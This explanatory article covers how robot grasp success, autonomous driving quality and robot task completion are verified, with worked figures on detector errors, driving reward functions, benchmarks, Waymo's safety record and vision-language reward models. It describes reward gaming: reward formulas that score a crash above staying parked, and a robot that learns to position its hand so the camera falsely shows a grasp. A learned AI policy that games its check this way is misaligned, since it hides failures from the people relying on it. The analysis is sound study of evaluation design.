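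*Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification* (Amargant, Hönig and Vincze, 2025) describes a more general check for a household robot with a camera in its head. One neural network finds the gripper in the image, and a second classifies the gripper as empty or holding an object. The researchers trained both networks on 12,000 computer-generated images and tested them on 518 real ones. They also tried GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that answers questions about images.

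| What the gripper held | Trained network correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| A rigid object | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| A soft object, such as clothing or a bag of crisps | 82.9% | 78.1% |

Soft objects were the main reason for using a camera, because they offer little resistance for a force or touch sensor to measure. They were also the only category where the specialised network did better than GPT-4o. The test pictures probably made an empty gripper too easy to recognise, since the researchers describe it as fully closed. A gripper that has stopped half open next to an object may look much more like a successful grasp.

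The remaining conditions are harder to judge from images. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of more than 235,000 picks of over 190,000 different products, collected in an Amazon warehouse. One task for software was to identify each product by comparing pictures of it with reference pictures of everything in the container. The better of two methods chose correctly only 79.5% of the time, even with pictures taken after the pick. Some products differed only in the coffee flavour printed on the label.

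A first attempt at detecting damage and double picks did worse. Using single images, a network caught 73% of packages that had opened or come apart and 34% of picks with more than one item, with false alarms on 5% of normal picks. Mitash and colleagues write that warehouses typically need to catch over 95% with fewer than 1% false alarms. If one pick in 100 took two items, the network would catch 34 of the 100 double picks in 10,000 picks and raise 495 false alarms. Later methods still had trouble with this data. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracies between 48% and 72.5% on it.

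### How errors add up

Even a fairly accurate detector can give a misleading picture. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 900 succeed. A detector that recognises 95% of successes and 80% of failures gives these results:

| | Detector reports success | Detector reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp succeeded | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Grasp failed | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

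The reported success rate is 87.5%, close to the true 90%. Only 20 of the 875 reported successes, about 2.3%, are false. But 45 of the 125 reported failures, or 36%, were actually successful grasps. Successes far outnumber failures, so misreporting a small share of the successes produces many false failures.

If p is the true success rate, a is the share of successes the detector recognises and b is the share of failures it recognises, the reported rate is

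$$r = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)$$

An engineer who knows a and b can work backwards to the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r-(1-b)}{a+b-1} = \frac{0.875-0.2}{0.75} = 0.9$$

This corrects the average but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. The engineer must also have measured a and b on attempts that people checked, and both may change with the objects or the lighting.

The same detector behaves very differently at other success rates:

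| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are failures | Share of reported failures that are successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 46% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 98% | 93.5% | 0.4% | 75% |

A robot that has just started learning is near the top of this table. With random movements, Levine and colleagues' robots succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts. At a 20% success rate, nearly half of the example detector's positive labels would be wrong. For a mature system that succeeds 98% of the time, most of the reported failures would actually be successes. With the actual error rates of Amargant and colleagues' network on rigid objects, about 62% of reported failures would be successes if the true success rate were 90%.

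### What an error costs

When a robot uses a grasp check to decide whether to try again, a false failure makes it put down an object it was already holding and lose a few seconds. After a false success, it moves on to the next step with an empty hand. Von Drigalski and colleagues found that small positioning errors often made assembly steps fail without the system detecting it.

If an order ships whenever the program detects a successful grasp, a false success costs much more than a needless retry. If a needless retry costs 2 cents and a wrong delivery costs $10, the 45 needless retries and 20 wrong deliveries in the example cost $200.90 per 1,000 attempts. A stricter detector that recognises only 80% of successes but 95% of failures would cause 180 needless retries and five wrong deliveries, which cost $53.60. The total is about a quarter as much, even though the detector makes almost three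 times as many mistakes. Engineers can often make this trade by changing the detector's threshold. Amargant and colleagues' network reports an empty gripper when the estimated probability that it is empty reaches 15%, rather than the usual 50%.

The effect of detection errors on training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Occasional random errors slow learning, although Kalashnikov and colleagues still got a very good policy from imperfect labels. But if the detector always misses small objects, the robot gets no reward for picking them up and may learn to leave them in the bin. False successes are more dangerous because they reward the wrong behaviour. A robot may learn to position its hand so that it appears in the camera image to be holding the object when it isn't.

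### Changing the task to make it checkable

Factories often avoid these problems by making the grasp predictable. A *fixture*, or jig, holds every part in the same position and orientation, and the gripper's fingertips may match the part's shape. If the part is a shaft 24 millimetres across, the fingers should stop 24 millimetres apart, and any other reading means the shaft is missing, tilted or the wrong size. A gauge or scale at the next station can check the part again.

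Robohub's *Evaluating what's easy and what's hard to automate in your workshop* (2015), by the gripper maker Robotiq, recommends starting with rigid parts that have flat surfaces and arrive in trays or at fixed locations, and classes picking from a bin as hard. This kind of preparation costs money, and von Drigalski and colleagues note that manufacturers use part-specific grippers and jigs only for runs of many thousands of identical pieces.

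Knowing the part in advance helps even when the robot picks it from a bin. In *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (2026), a camera compares the outline of the part in the gripper with the outline it should have after a correct grasp. If they don't match, the robot rejects the grasp and tries again. The software only needs to recognise one correct position, which is much easier than working out what has gone wrong. It doesn't try to correct the insertion, because the camera can't see the part from every side.

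Warehouses handle too many products to build a fixture for each one, but they can add other checks. In the warehouse that Mitash and colleagues studied, several barcode scanners around the robot scanned each item after the pick to identify it. If none could read the barcode, a person scanned the item by hand.

Amazon went further with a robot that puts products into fabric storage shelves. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person first inspects each item, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor one at a time. The robot's two flat fingers have built-in conveyor belts that roll each item into the gripper, so the robot doesn't need to pick it up from a pile. The robot is designed to handle 80% of the warehouse's items.

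During insertion, software compares the finger opening with the item's expected width and checks whether the belts have stalled. If the item is still in the gripper, the robot takes it back for another attempt. Thin and soft items can defeat these checks, and then the robot may drop the item. People reviewed the outcomes of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% |
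| Item not stored, but still safely in the gripper | 9.3% |
| Item dropped on the floor | 3.8% |
| Damage | 0.2% |
| Other defects, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

Item tracking labelled the drops and the safe failures automatically, but Amazon still had people check every result. Falls to the floor were the leading cause of damage.

### Amazon's package-picking robots

The best-documented large system is Robin, an Amazon robot arm that takes packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and places them on small mobile robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how Robin chooses what to pick. Robin can take any package it can reach, then scan it and send it to the right place, so the "right object" condition does not apply to the grasp. The remaining failures are finding no feasible pick, dropping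 a package, and taking more than one.

Robin can apply its eight suction cups at many places on a pile. A program estimates each possible pick's probability of success from features such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of cups in use and how well they line up with the surface. Robin tries the most promising picks first, after checking that the arm can reach them without a collision. The program learned from about 395,000 earlier picks with known outcomes, including nearly 60,000 failures. The team included extra failures because they are rare in normal operation.

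Because failures are rare, accuracy is also a poor measure of the program. A program that predicted success every time would be right for over 94% of picks but couldn't help a robot choose between them. Li and colleagues instead measured how often the program gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would achieve 50%. Their best model achieved 76% for picks near the centre of a package and 85% for picks anywhere on it. Some of the failures it didn't predict came from worn suction cups, which the features didn't include.

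Even this imperfect ranking raised the success rate from 95.02% to 96.20% in a comparison of about 180,000 picks, cutting failures by almost a quarter. In a larger test, with more than a million picks per method, ranking by predicted success had a success rate of 93.73%, compared with 92.28% for the best hand-written rule. Amazon then used the system for more than 200 million packages, with a success rate of 98%. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), from the same team, reports that the robots had handled over 2 billion packages.

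The program only has to find a better option among many before the grasp, so it can be wrong quite often and still help. But its training depends on outcomes that other parts of the system record after each pick. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for unpackaged products, with 275,000 labelled picks and about 11 successes for every failure. Their neural network ranked a success above a failure 90.6% of the time, about four percentage points more than a model of the earlier type.

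### The grasps this leaves out

Suction works badly on anything that lets air through. *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026) reports that a suction gripper failed on every plastic bag and mesh bag, even when the bag lay by itself, and the researchers left both out of the gripper's later tests. At Amazon, people likewise handle liquids and other items that are unsuitable for the storage robot. A robot's high success rate at work therefore covers only the objects people let it handle.

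Homes have few barcodes, fixtures or lists of expected weights. Lifting is also the wrong test for many household grasps. A robot opening a cupboard has to grip the handle firmly but doesn't lift it. To fold a shirt, a robot has to hold it at two particular corners, but a shirt hanging from one sleeve would still pass every test for being held and lifted. A robot handing someone a knife should hold it so that the person can take the handle, and readings of finger opening, current or weight can't confirm that.

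## How does a program tell whether a car has driven well?

A camera or a scale can check the result of a robot's grasp within a second, but a car's final position shows little about how well it drove. A taxi that delivers its passenger to the right address may have run a red light, braked late enough to frighten the passenger, and forced a cyclist onto the pavement. A program that judges driving therefore has to score the whole trip.

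*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists eight things a full score might include: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Even progress is hard to define. Suppose one car always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover half the requested distance on average, but most passengers would rather have a cancelled ride than be left halfway. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, a day in court or a prison sentence, which have no common unit. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car had plenty of room.

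The program then has to combine all this into one number. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, partly because governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020. At that price, a car that causes one death every 100 million kilometres costs 11.6 cents per kilometre in risk, or $1.16 for a ten-kilometre trip. If more aggressive software saved a minute on that trip but doubled the risk, the minute would have to be worth more than $1.16 to justify the change.

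### Why counting crashes is not enough

A much simpler score is the number of crashes per mile, but serious crashes are rare. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. A car that was only as safe as those drivers would get through m million miles without such a crash with probability

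$$e^{-0.21\,m}$$

If a car were no safer, its chance of avoiding a serious crash would fall to 5% at about 14 million miles. A developer would therefore need to drive that far without a serious crash to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its car was safer. A hundred test cars each driving 200 miles a day would take about two years, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the software changes.

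A crash count also records very different events as one crash each and leaves out details such as how long they lasted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's crashes individually. In two of them, nothing hit the Waymo, and one of those involved a pickup truck that fell off a bridge. In another, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo that was moving at 35 miles per hour. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at four miles per hour, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

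Severity varies just as much. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars on public roads. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

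California also collects the number of miles per *disengagement*, which is when the software switches off or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver lowers this number while preventing collisions, so the same car can look worse on one measure and better on the other. Neither measure counts dangerous driving that happens to end well, so a car that overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody has the same record as one that waited.

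### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Researchers who train driving policies by reinforcement learning have to write a formula, called a reward function, that scores the driving. Knox and colleagues reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping rewards. Some rewarded overtaking, while others penalised changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane, steering anything but straight, or having the turn signal on. Such terms can encourage bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the ten papers that the team studied closely used shaping rewards, and none of the eight separated them from the reward for the task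 itself.

The team then compared two simple trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher score. (In the tenth paper's task, a collision seemed to be impossible.)

The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives one point per metre of progress, 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed, and small penalties for damage and for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h scores about

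$$\underbrace{500}_{\text{metres}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{speed}} - \underbrace{2}_{\text{wrong lane}} - \underbrace{0.00002}_{\text{damage}} \approx 501$$

The parked car scores 0. Writing off the vehicle costs less than driving a millimetre earns.

One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be held to the standards of real roads. The other six were for ordinary driving. Even so, these rewards don't make crashing the best policy. The same CARLA formula gives 1,003 points for completing the trip, so a policy that can drive safely scores more by doing so than by crashing. But a policy that can't drive safely still scores more by setting off than by staying put.

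### How many crashes a penalty accepts

A reward function that penalises crashes can pass the parked-car test and still give a higher score to a car that crashes far too often than to one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues measure this by calculating the crash rate above which parking would score higher than driving.

Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre and takes away C points for a crash. A completed trip of ten kilometres scores 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − C, and staying parked scores 0. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

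$$10\,p + (5-C)(1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C-5}{10}$$

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of completed trips for each crash. Every completed trip covers ten kilometres and the trip with the crash covers five, so the distance per crash is

$$10 \cdot \frac{C-5}{10} + 5 = C \ \text{kilometres}$$

With a penalty of 10, a crash every ten kilometres is acceptable, which here means that two trips in three end in a crash. If the penalty is below 5, a car scores more for a trip that ends in a crash than for staying parked.

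Waymo cites a US average of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, or one for about every 490,000 kilometres driven. In this example, the penalty C would have to be about 490,000 to require a crash rate no worse than that average.

The two rewards that preferred the parked car came nowhere near this. One, for crossing intersections, gives 1 point for getting across, takes away 10 for a collision, and takes away 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. The break-even success rate is then

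$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} \approx 0.83$$

or about five crossings per crash. Since a crossing is only 20 metres long, the reward accepts a crash every 110 metres. The stricter reward accepts one about every kilometre. For comparison, the team estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that, and even the strictest would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

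Such mild penalties are useful early in training, because a new policy crashes constantly and may learn never to move if each crash subtracts 490,000 points. Knox and colleagues recommend starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. Rudin's and Seo's teams similarly started their walking robots on easier ground or with smaller penalties.

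The rewards in this test date from 2017 to 2020. They come from academic research, mostly in simulators, and aren't evidence about the formulas robotaxi companies use. The exact distances depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, but anyone can apply the same test to a new reward in a few minutes.

### Recorded drives and simulated ones

A developer who wants to compare two driving programs today usually starts with recordings. In an *open-loop* test, the program receives the camera images from a real drive and predicts where the car should go over the next few seconds, but it never controls anything. The most common score is the average distance between the predicted positions and the ones the recorded driver actually reached:

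$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| \hat y_t - y_t \right\|$$

where ŷ is the predicted position, y is the recorded one, and T is the number of moments compared. This is cheap to compute, but it treats a metre towards an empty lane and a metre towards a cyclist as equally bad. It also treats the recorded driver's choice as the only right one. If the driver went round a stopped van, a program that would have waited behind it gets a large error.

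Researchers found that a program can score well on nuScenes, a popular set of driving recordings, without using the images, just by continuing the car's recent movement. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025), a paper from Waymo, mentions this as a sign that nuScenes may not suit complex planning.

Open-loop tests also hide errors that build up. If a steering error leaves a car pointing one degree off course at 15 metres per second, the car moves 26 centimetres sideways each second. After five seconds on the road, it would be 1.3 metres off, perhaps in the next lane. An open-loop test doesn't show this drift because every image was recorded on the human driver's path.

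A *closed-loop* test carries out the program's commands in a simulator, so each mistake changes what happens next. nuPlan, a benchmark that the self-driving company Motional released in 2021, works this way with recorded traffic. The other vehicles can repeat their recorded movements or react to the car by a simple rule. Repeating them is more faithful to the recording until the tested car does something the recorded driver didn't. If it brakes earlier, the vehicle behind may drive into it.

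Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ sharply. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues compared planners on nuPlan and found that predicting the human driver's path (the open-loop test) and driving well in the simulator (the closed-loop test) were separate skills. The planner that predicted best ignored all other traffic and used only the car's own movement and the centre line of its route. Simple hand-written rules did very well in the closed-loop test.

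NAVSIM, released in 2024, is a compromise. The program plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment, and a simulator carries out the plan while the rest of the traffic follows the recording. The score combines conditions that have to hold with qualities that can offset each other:

$$\text{score} = N \cdot D \cdot \frac{5P + 5T + 2K}{12}$$

N drops to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and D drops to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. P measures progress from 0 to 1. T is 1 if the car never comes within a short time of hitting something, and K is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Because the score is multiplied by N and D, progress cannot make up for a collision, which fixes the main fault of the 2017 CARLA reward.

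Now suppose a scooter falls over in front of the car, and three programs respond differently:

| Response | N | D | P | T | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard and stops in time | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Swerves with two wheels on the verge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its speed and misses by centimetres | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |

The near miss scores the same as the emergency stop, and the swerve scores zero, though it may have been the best option if there was no room to brake. Xu and colleagues object that a car may reasonably leave the road in an emergency and that comfort should then come second. They also note that the simulator needs the position and future path of everything the car might hit, which is hard to provide for a flock of birds. Their complaint that the score heavily favours comfort seems overstated, because comfort makes up only a sixth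 of it. A second version of NAVSIM, from 2025, adds terms for traffic lights and driving direction, and drops some penalties when the recorded human driver broke the same rule.

### Asking people to rate the alternatives

Xu and colleagues replaced the formula with human judgement for unusual situations. They searched Waymo's driving logs for rare events such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and uniformed people directing traffic. In one set of 6.4 million miles of driving, software marked 0.1% as unusual, and people kept about a third of that. The published dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each.

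In each clip, a trained rater finds the moment the car has to make a decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the rater picks three, at least one of which must show good driving. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and raters can take off more if several problems occur together.

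The Rater Feedback Score then measures how close a program's own plan comes to a well-rated path. At normal speeds, the plan gets a path's full rating if it's within one metre sideways and four metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Slower cars have to stay closer. Outside these limits the score falls quickly:

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max(e-1,\;0)}$$

Here s is the path's rating and e is the plan's error divided by the limit, in whichever direction is worse. Suppose the best path is rated 10 and the plan is 1.2 metres to the side of it after three seconds, when the limit is 1 metre. Then e is 1.2 and the score at that point is 6.3. If the plan is within the limit after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is about 8.2. The plan receives the highest score it earns against any of the three paths, and no plan can score below 4.

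The rater score handles the stopped van well, because waiting and going round can both be rated highly. Among 19 programs submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, the rankings by rater score and by distance error agreed only loosely. WayNet, for example, had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most.

However, the minimum score of 4 hides differences between plans that are far from every rated path. In one of the paper's examples, a program turns right when all three rated paths turn left, and it gets 4. A plan that went far from the rated paths and ran over a pedestrian would also get 4, and so would a sensible fourth option that the rater hadn't picked.

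There is still little evidence that the score measures good driving. When Xu and colleagues gave a model more training on rare events, more cameras and several tries per scene, its score rose as they expected, from 7.14 to 7.39. But they didn't test whether cars with higher scores drive better. The test is also open-loop, which they attribute to the high cost of simulating realistic camera images.

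### Ranked rules and safe distances

The raters' points allow trade-offs that few people would accept. Needless braking and an inefficient lane change together count for 2 points, as much as one safety problem. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* to avoid such trade-offs. A rulebook lists rules in order of priority, each with a measure of how badly a drive breaks it. The program compares two drives on the most important rule first and uses a lower rule only if the drives are equal on the higher ones.

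For the falling scooter, the rules, in order of priority, might be to keep a safe distance from people, stay on the road, drive smoothly, and make progress. The program can then rank the three responses without anyone deciding how many points the rider's safety is worth. The near miss ranks last because it breaks the first rule, and the swerve ranks second because it breaks the second. The emergency stop ranks first, although it breaks the last two.

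A strict order can also produce absurd results. If staying in the lane ranks above making progress, a car will wait forever behind a parked delivery van, because crossing the line by ten centimetres counts as worse than any delay. Engineers can add a tolerance or an exception for parked vehicles, but then they are back to listing cases one by one. Censi and colleagues also allow some rules to have no priority over each other. This is useful where countries or companies disagree, but it means that the rulebook doesn't always determine which of two drives is better.

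Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017, tackles a smaller question: whether the car would be to blame for a crash. It turns principles such as "don't hit the car in front" into formulas. The minimum distance to the car in front is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

(or zero if this is negative). The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a until it reacts. It then brakes at rate b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

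Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

$$d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \ \text{metres}$$

If the engineers assume that the rear car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the distance shrinks to 36 metres. The longer gap is nearly three seconds, and in heavy traffic other drivers would probably keep moving into it. The 36-metre gap is safe only if the brakes and road surface are as good as the engineers assumed.

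A program can check this formula at every moment of a drive, so unlike a crash count, it detects when a car follows too closely without crashing. The check needs accurate measurements of the other car's speed and distance, which are easy to get in a simulator and harder to get on a wet road at night. The formula also covers only safety, so a car that stays parked in a garage follows all of Mobileye's rules.

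### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues that engineers shouldn't try to write such judgements down. Tesla trains a neural network that goes directly from camera images to driving commands, largely by learning from human drivers. In his example, a large puddle covers the car's lane. Entering the oncoming lane is usually dangerous, but here the cameras show that the road is clear far enough ahead, so going round the puddle is better. Elluswamy says this trade-off is hard to put into code but easy for a person looking at the scene to make.

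Part of the decision to steer around a puddle is easy to code. If passing the puddle takes five seconds at 15 metres per second and an oncoming car might be doing 25, the driver needs 200 metres of clear road. It is harder to estimate how deep the water is, whether it hides a pothole, and whether avoiding it is worth a small risk in the other lane. If a strict rule ranked staying out of the oncoming lane above comfort, the car would drive through every puddle it couldn't avoid within its own lane.

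Learning from drivers may well teach a network to choose what to do, but somebody still has to check whether it has learned the right thing. It may have learned to go round puddles only when the road is clear, or to swerve around any dark, shiny patch, even a sheet of black plastic when a lorry is coming the other way. Both versions would behave the same in many recordings. Matching the recorded driver isn't a reliable test either, because another careful driver might have slowed down and gone through the water.

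Elluswamy's argument therefore counts against hand-written evaluators as much as against hand-written driving rules. Waymo's raters avoid the problem by judging each scene individually. They could give 10 points for going round the puddle and 8 for driving through it slowly, without needing a general rule for puddles. But a person has to look at every new scene, and the ratings cover only the paths the rater chose.

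### Waymo's record in 2026

The strongest evidence that driverless cars can drive well still comes from crash counts. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human at the wheel. They were in about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They were in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

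Intersections account for the largest share of the difference, a little under half. There, 15 crashes between vehicles injured someone, compared with an expected 404. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell only by about half, from 169 to 88. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how many a better driver could have prevented.

A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers requires adjusting the human crash rate. Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone may have been hurt, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police, so the company raises the human rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human rate toward the areas where its cars drive most, because the rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

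Waymo produced these figures itself, but the independent study from IIHS also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police. The second figure varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

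Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to resume them in July (Holt, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

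A car that enters a construction zone and drives between road workers at freeway speed has driven badly even if it hits nothing, but a crash count would not include it. The department based its order on the repeated entries themselves.

Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. One of the recalls still had no fix at the end of the month. The traffic rules involved are easy to state, but to check whether a car has followed them, a program has to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane its map shows as open, or that a raised hand belongs to a police officer and means stop.

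## Can a trained vision model judge whether a robot succeeded?

A scale under a bin can detect a missing mug but not an open drawer, and a formula for following distance doesn't help judge whether a table is clean. A person can judge all of these by watching a video and reading the task description. Researchers now train *vision-language models*, neural networks that take images or video together with text and answer in text, to do the same. People call such a model a *reward model* when they use its score as a reward or to select good attempts from recordings. Researchers hope that one model can judge thousands of tasks without anyone writing a new check for each.

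On a familiar robot with familiar cameras, the best of these models are now right about 95% of the time. On unfamiliar robots they are right about 80% of the time, and they do much worse at detecting that a robot has undone its own work.

### From video and instruction to verdict

Earlier success classifiers were narrower. In VICE (2018), Justin Fu, Avi Singh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task, using images of the finished job as examples of success and images from the robot's own attempts as counterexamples. For SuccessVQA (2023), Yuqing Du and colleagues trained Flamingo, an early vision-language model, to answer a written question about whether a video showed the robot completing the task, so a new task needed only a new question. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, late 2026) lists 114 methods that judge robots with general-purpose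 vision or language models.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a simple design. A program takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. It passes them to the model along with the instruction, for instance to put a ring on a wooden peg, and a note that only a task completed by the end of the video counts as a success. The model doesn't write an explanation. The program reads only the scores z that the model gives to "true" and "false" as the next word of its answer, and turns them into a probability of success:

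$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}/T}+e^{z_{\text{false}}/T}}$$

T adjusts how confident the answers are. Chen set it to 0.9 after comparing the model's probabilities with known outcomes. At that setting, if "true" scores 2 points more than "false", p is about 90%. One verdict takes about a quarter of a second on a data-centre graphics processor and costs around 0.02 cents, not counting loading the video.

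The earlier frames help the model judge success, even though the question is about how the attempt ended. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories, the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time when it saw all the frames, and 78% of the time when it saw only the final ones.

Other reward models return a grade from 1 to 5, a percentage of progress, which of two moments is better, or the number of seconds left. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that progress is harder to estimate than success because the model has to work out which parts of the task the robot has already completed, and a single image may not show this. A hand holding a cup halfway to a shelf looks the same whether it is putting the cup away or taking it down.

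### Making failures out of successes

A model needs examples of failure to learn what it looks like, and these are scarce. Most robot video comes from people steering robots to demonstrate a task, so nearly all of it shows the task going well. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million, and gave every one they used the top grade. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) list 838 failures among about 12,500 usable recordings from RH20T, a smaller collection whose operators rated each recording.

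Lee and colleagues therefore turned successful videos into failures, partly by changing the instruction paired with each video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is a success if that was the instruction. If the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video shows partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If the instruction is to clean the pot, the video shows no progress. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, described each video and planned instructions that would earn each of the lower grades. A smaller model wrote out the instructions, and GPT-5 mini then threw out any set that didn't fit the video.

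They also kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished. In both cases the grade depends only on the final state:

| Grade | What the final state shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the task |
| 2 | A small change, not nearly enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several smaller ones missing |
| 4 | One minor requirement missing |
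| 5 | Everything the instruction required |

Lee and colleagues added RoboArena, a set of trials of real robot policies that people had scored, including natural failures. This brought the training set to 45,072 graded attempts. They used it to train the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

Training on manufactured failures greatly reduced the smaller version's error. Its average error on the five-point scale was 0.85 with the full training set, 1.08 without the shortened videos, and 1.45 without any manufactured failures. But on the RoboArena part of the test, where the failures were natural, leaving out the manufactured ones made no real difference (0.80 against 0.81). The experiment therefore doesn't show that manufactured failures help a model judge natural ones, because all the failures in the rest of the test came from the same manufacturing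 process as the training data. Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single type of robot are too narrow a basis for a general model, which may still be true.

Training a model on videos edited to resemble failures may not help much. Liang and colleagues point out that each kind of edit teaches its own distinction. Some developers play videos backwards to teach a model that progress can go down, but a cup that slips from a gripper and rolls away doesn't look like a lift in reverse. A shortened video stops with the arm in mid-movement, whereas after a real failure the arm may withdraw just as it does after a success. Chen, who also trained on shortened videos, warns that some of the labels are wrong because the robot had already completed the instruction before the cut.

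### RoboReward's benchmark and a real robot arm

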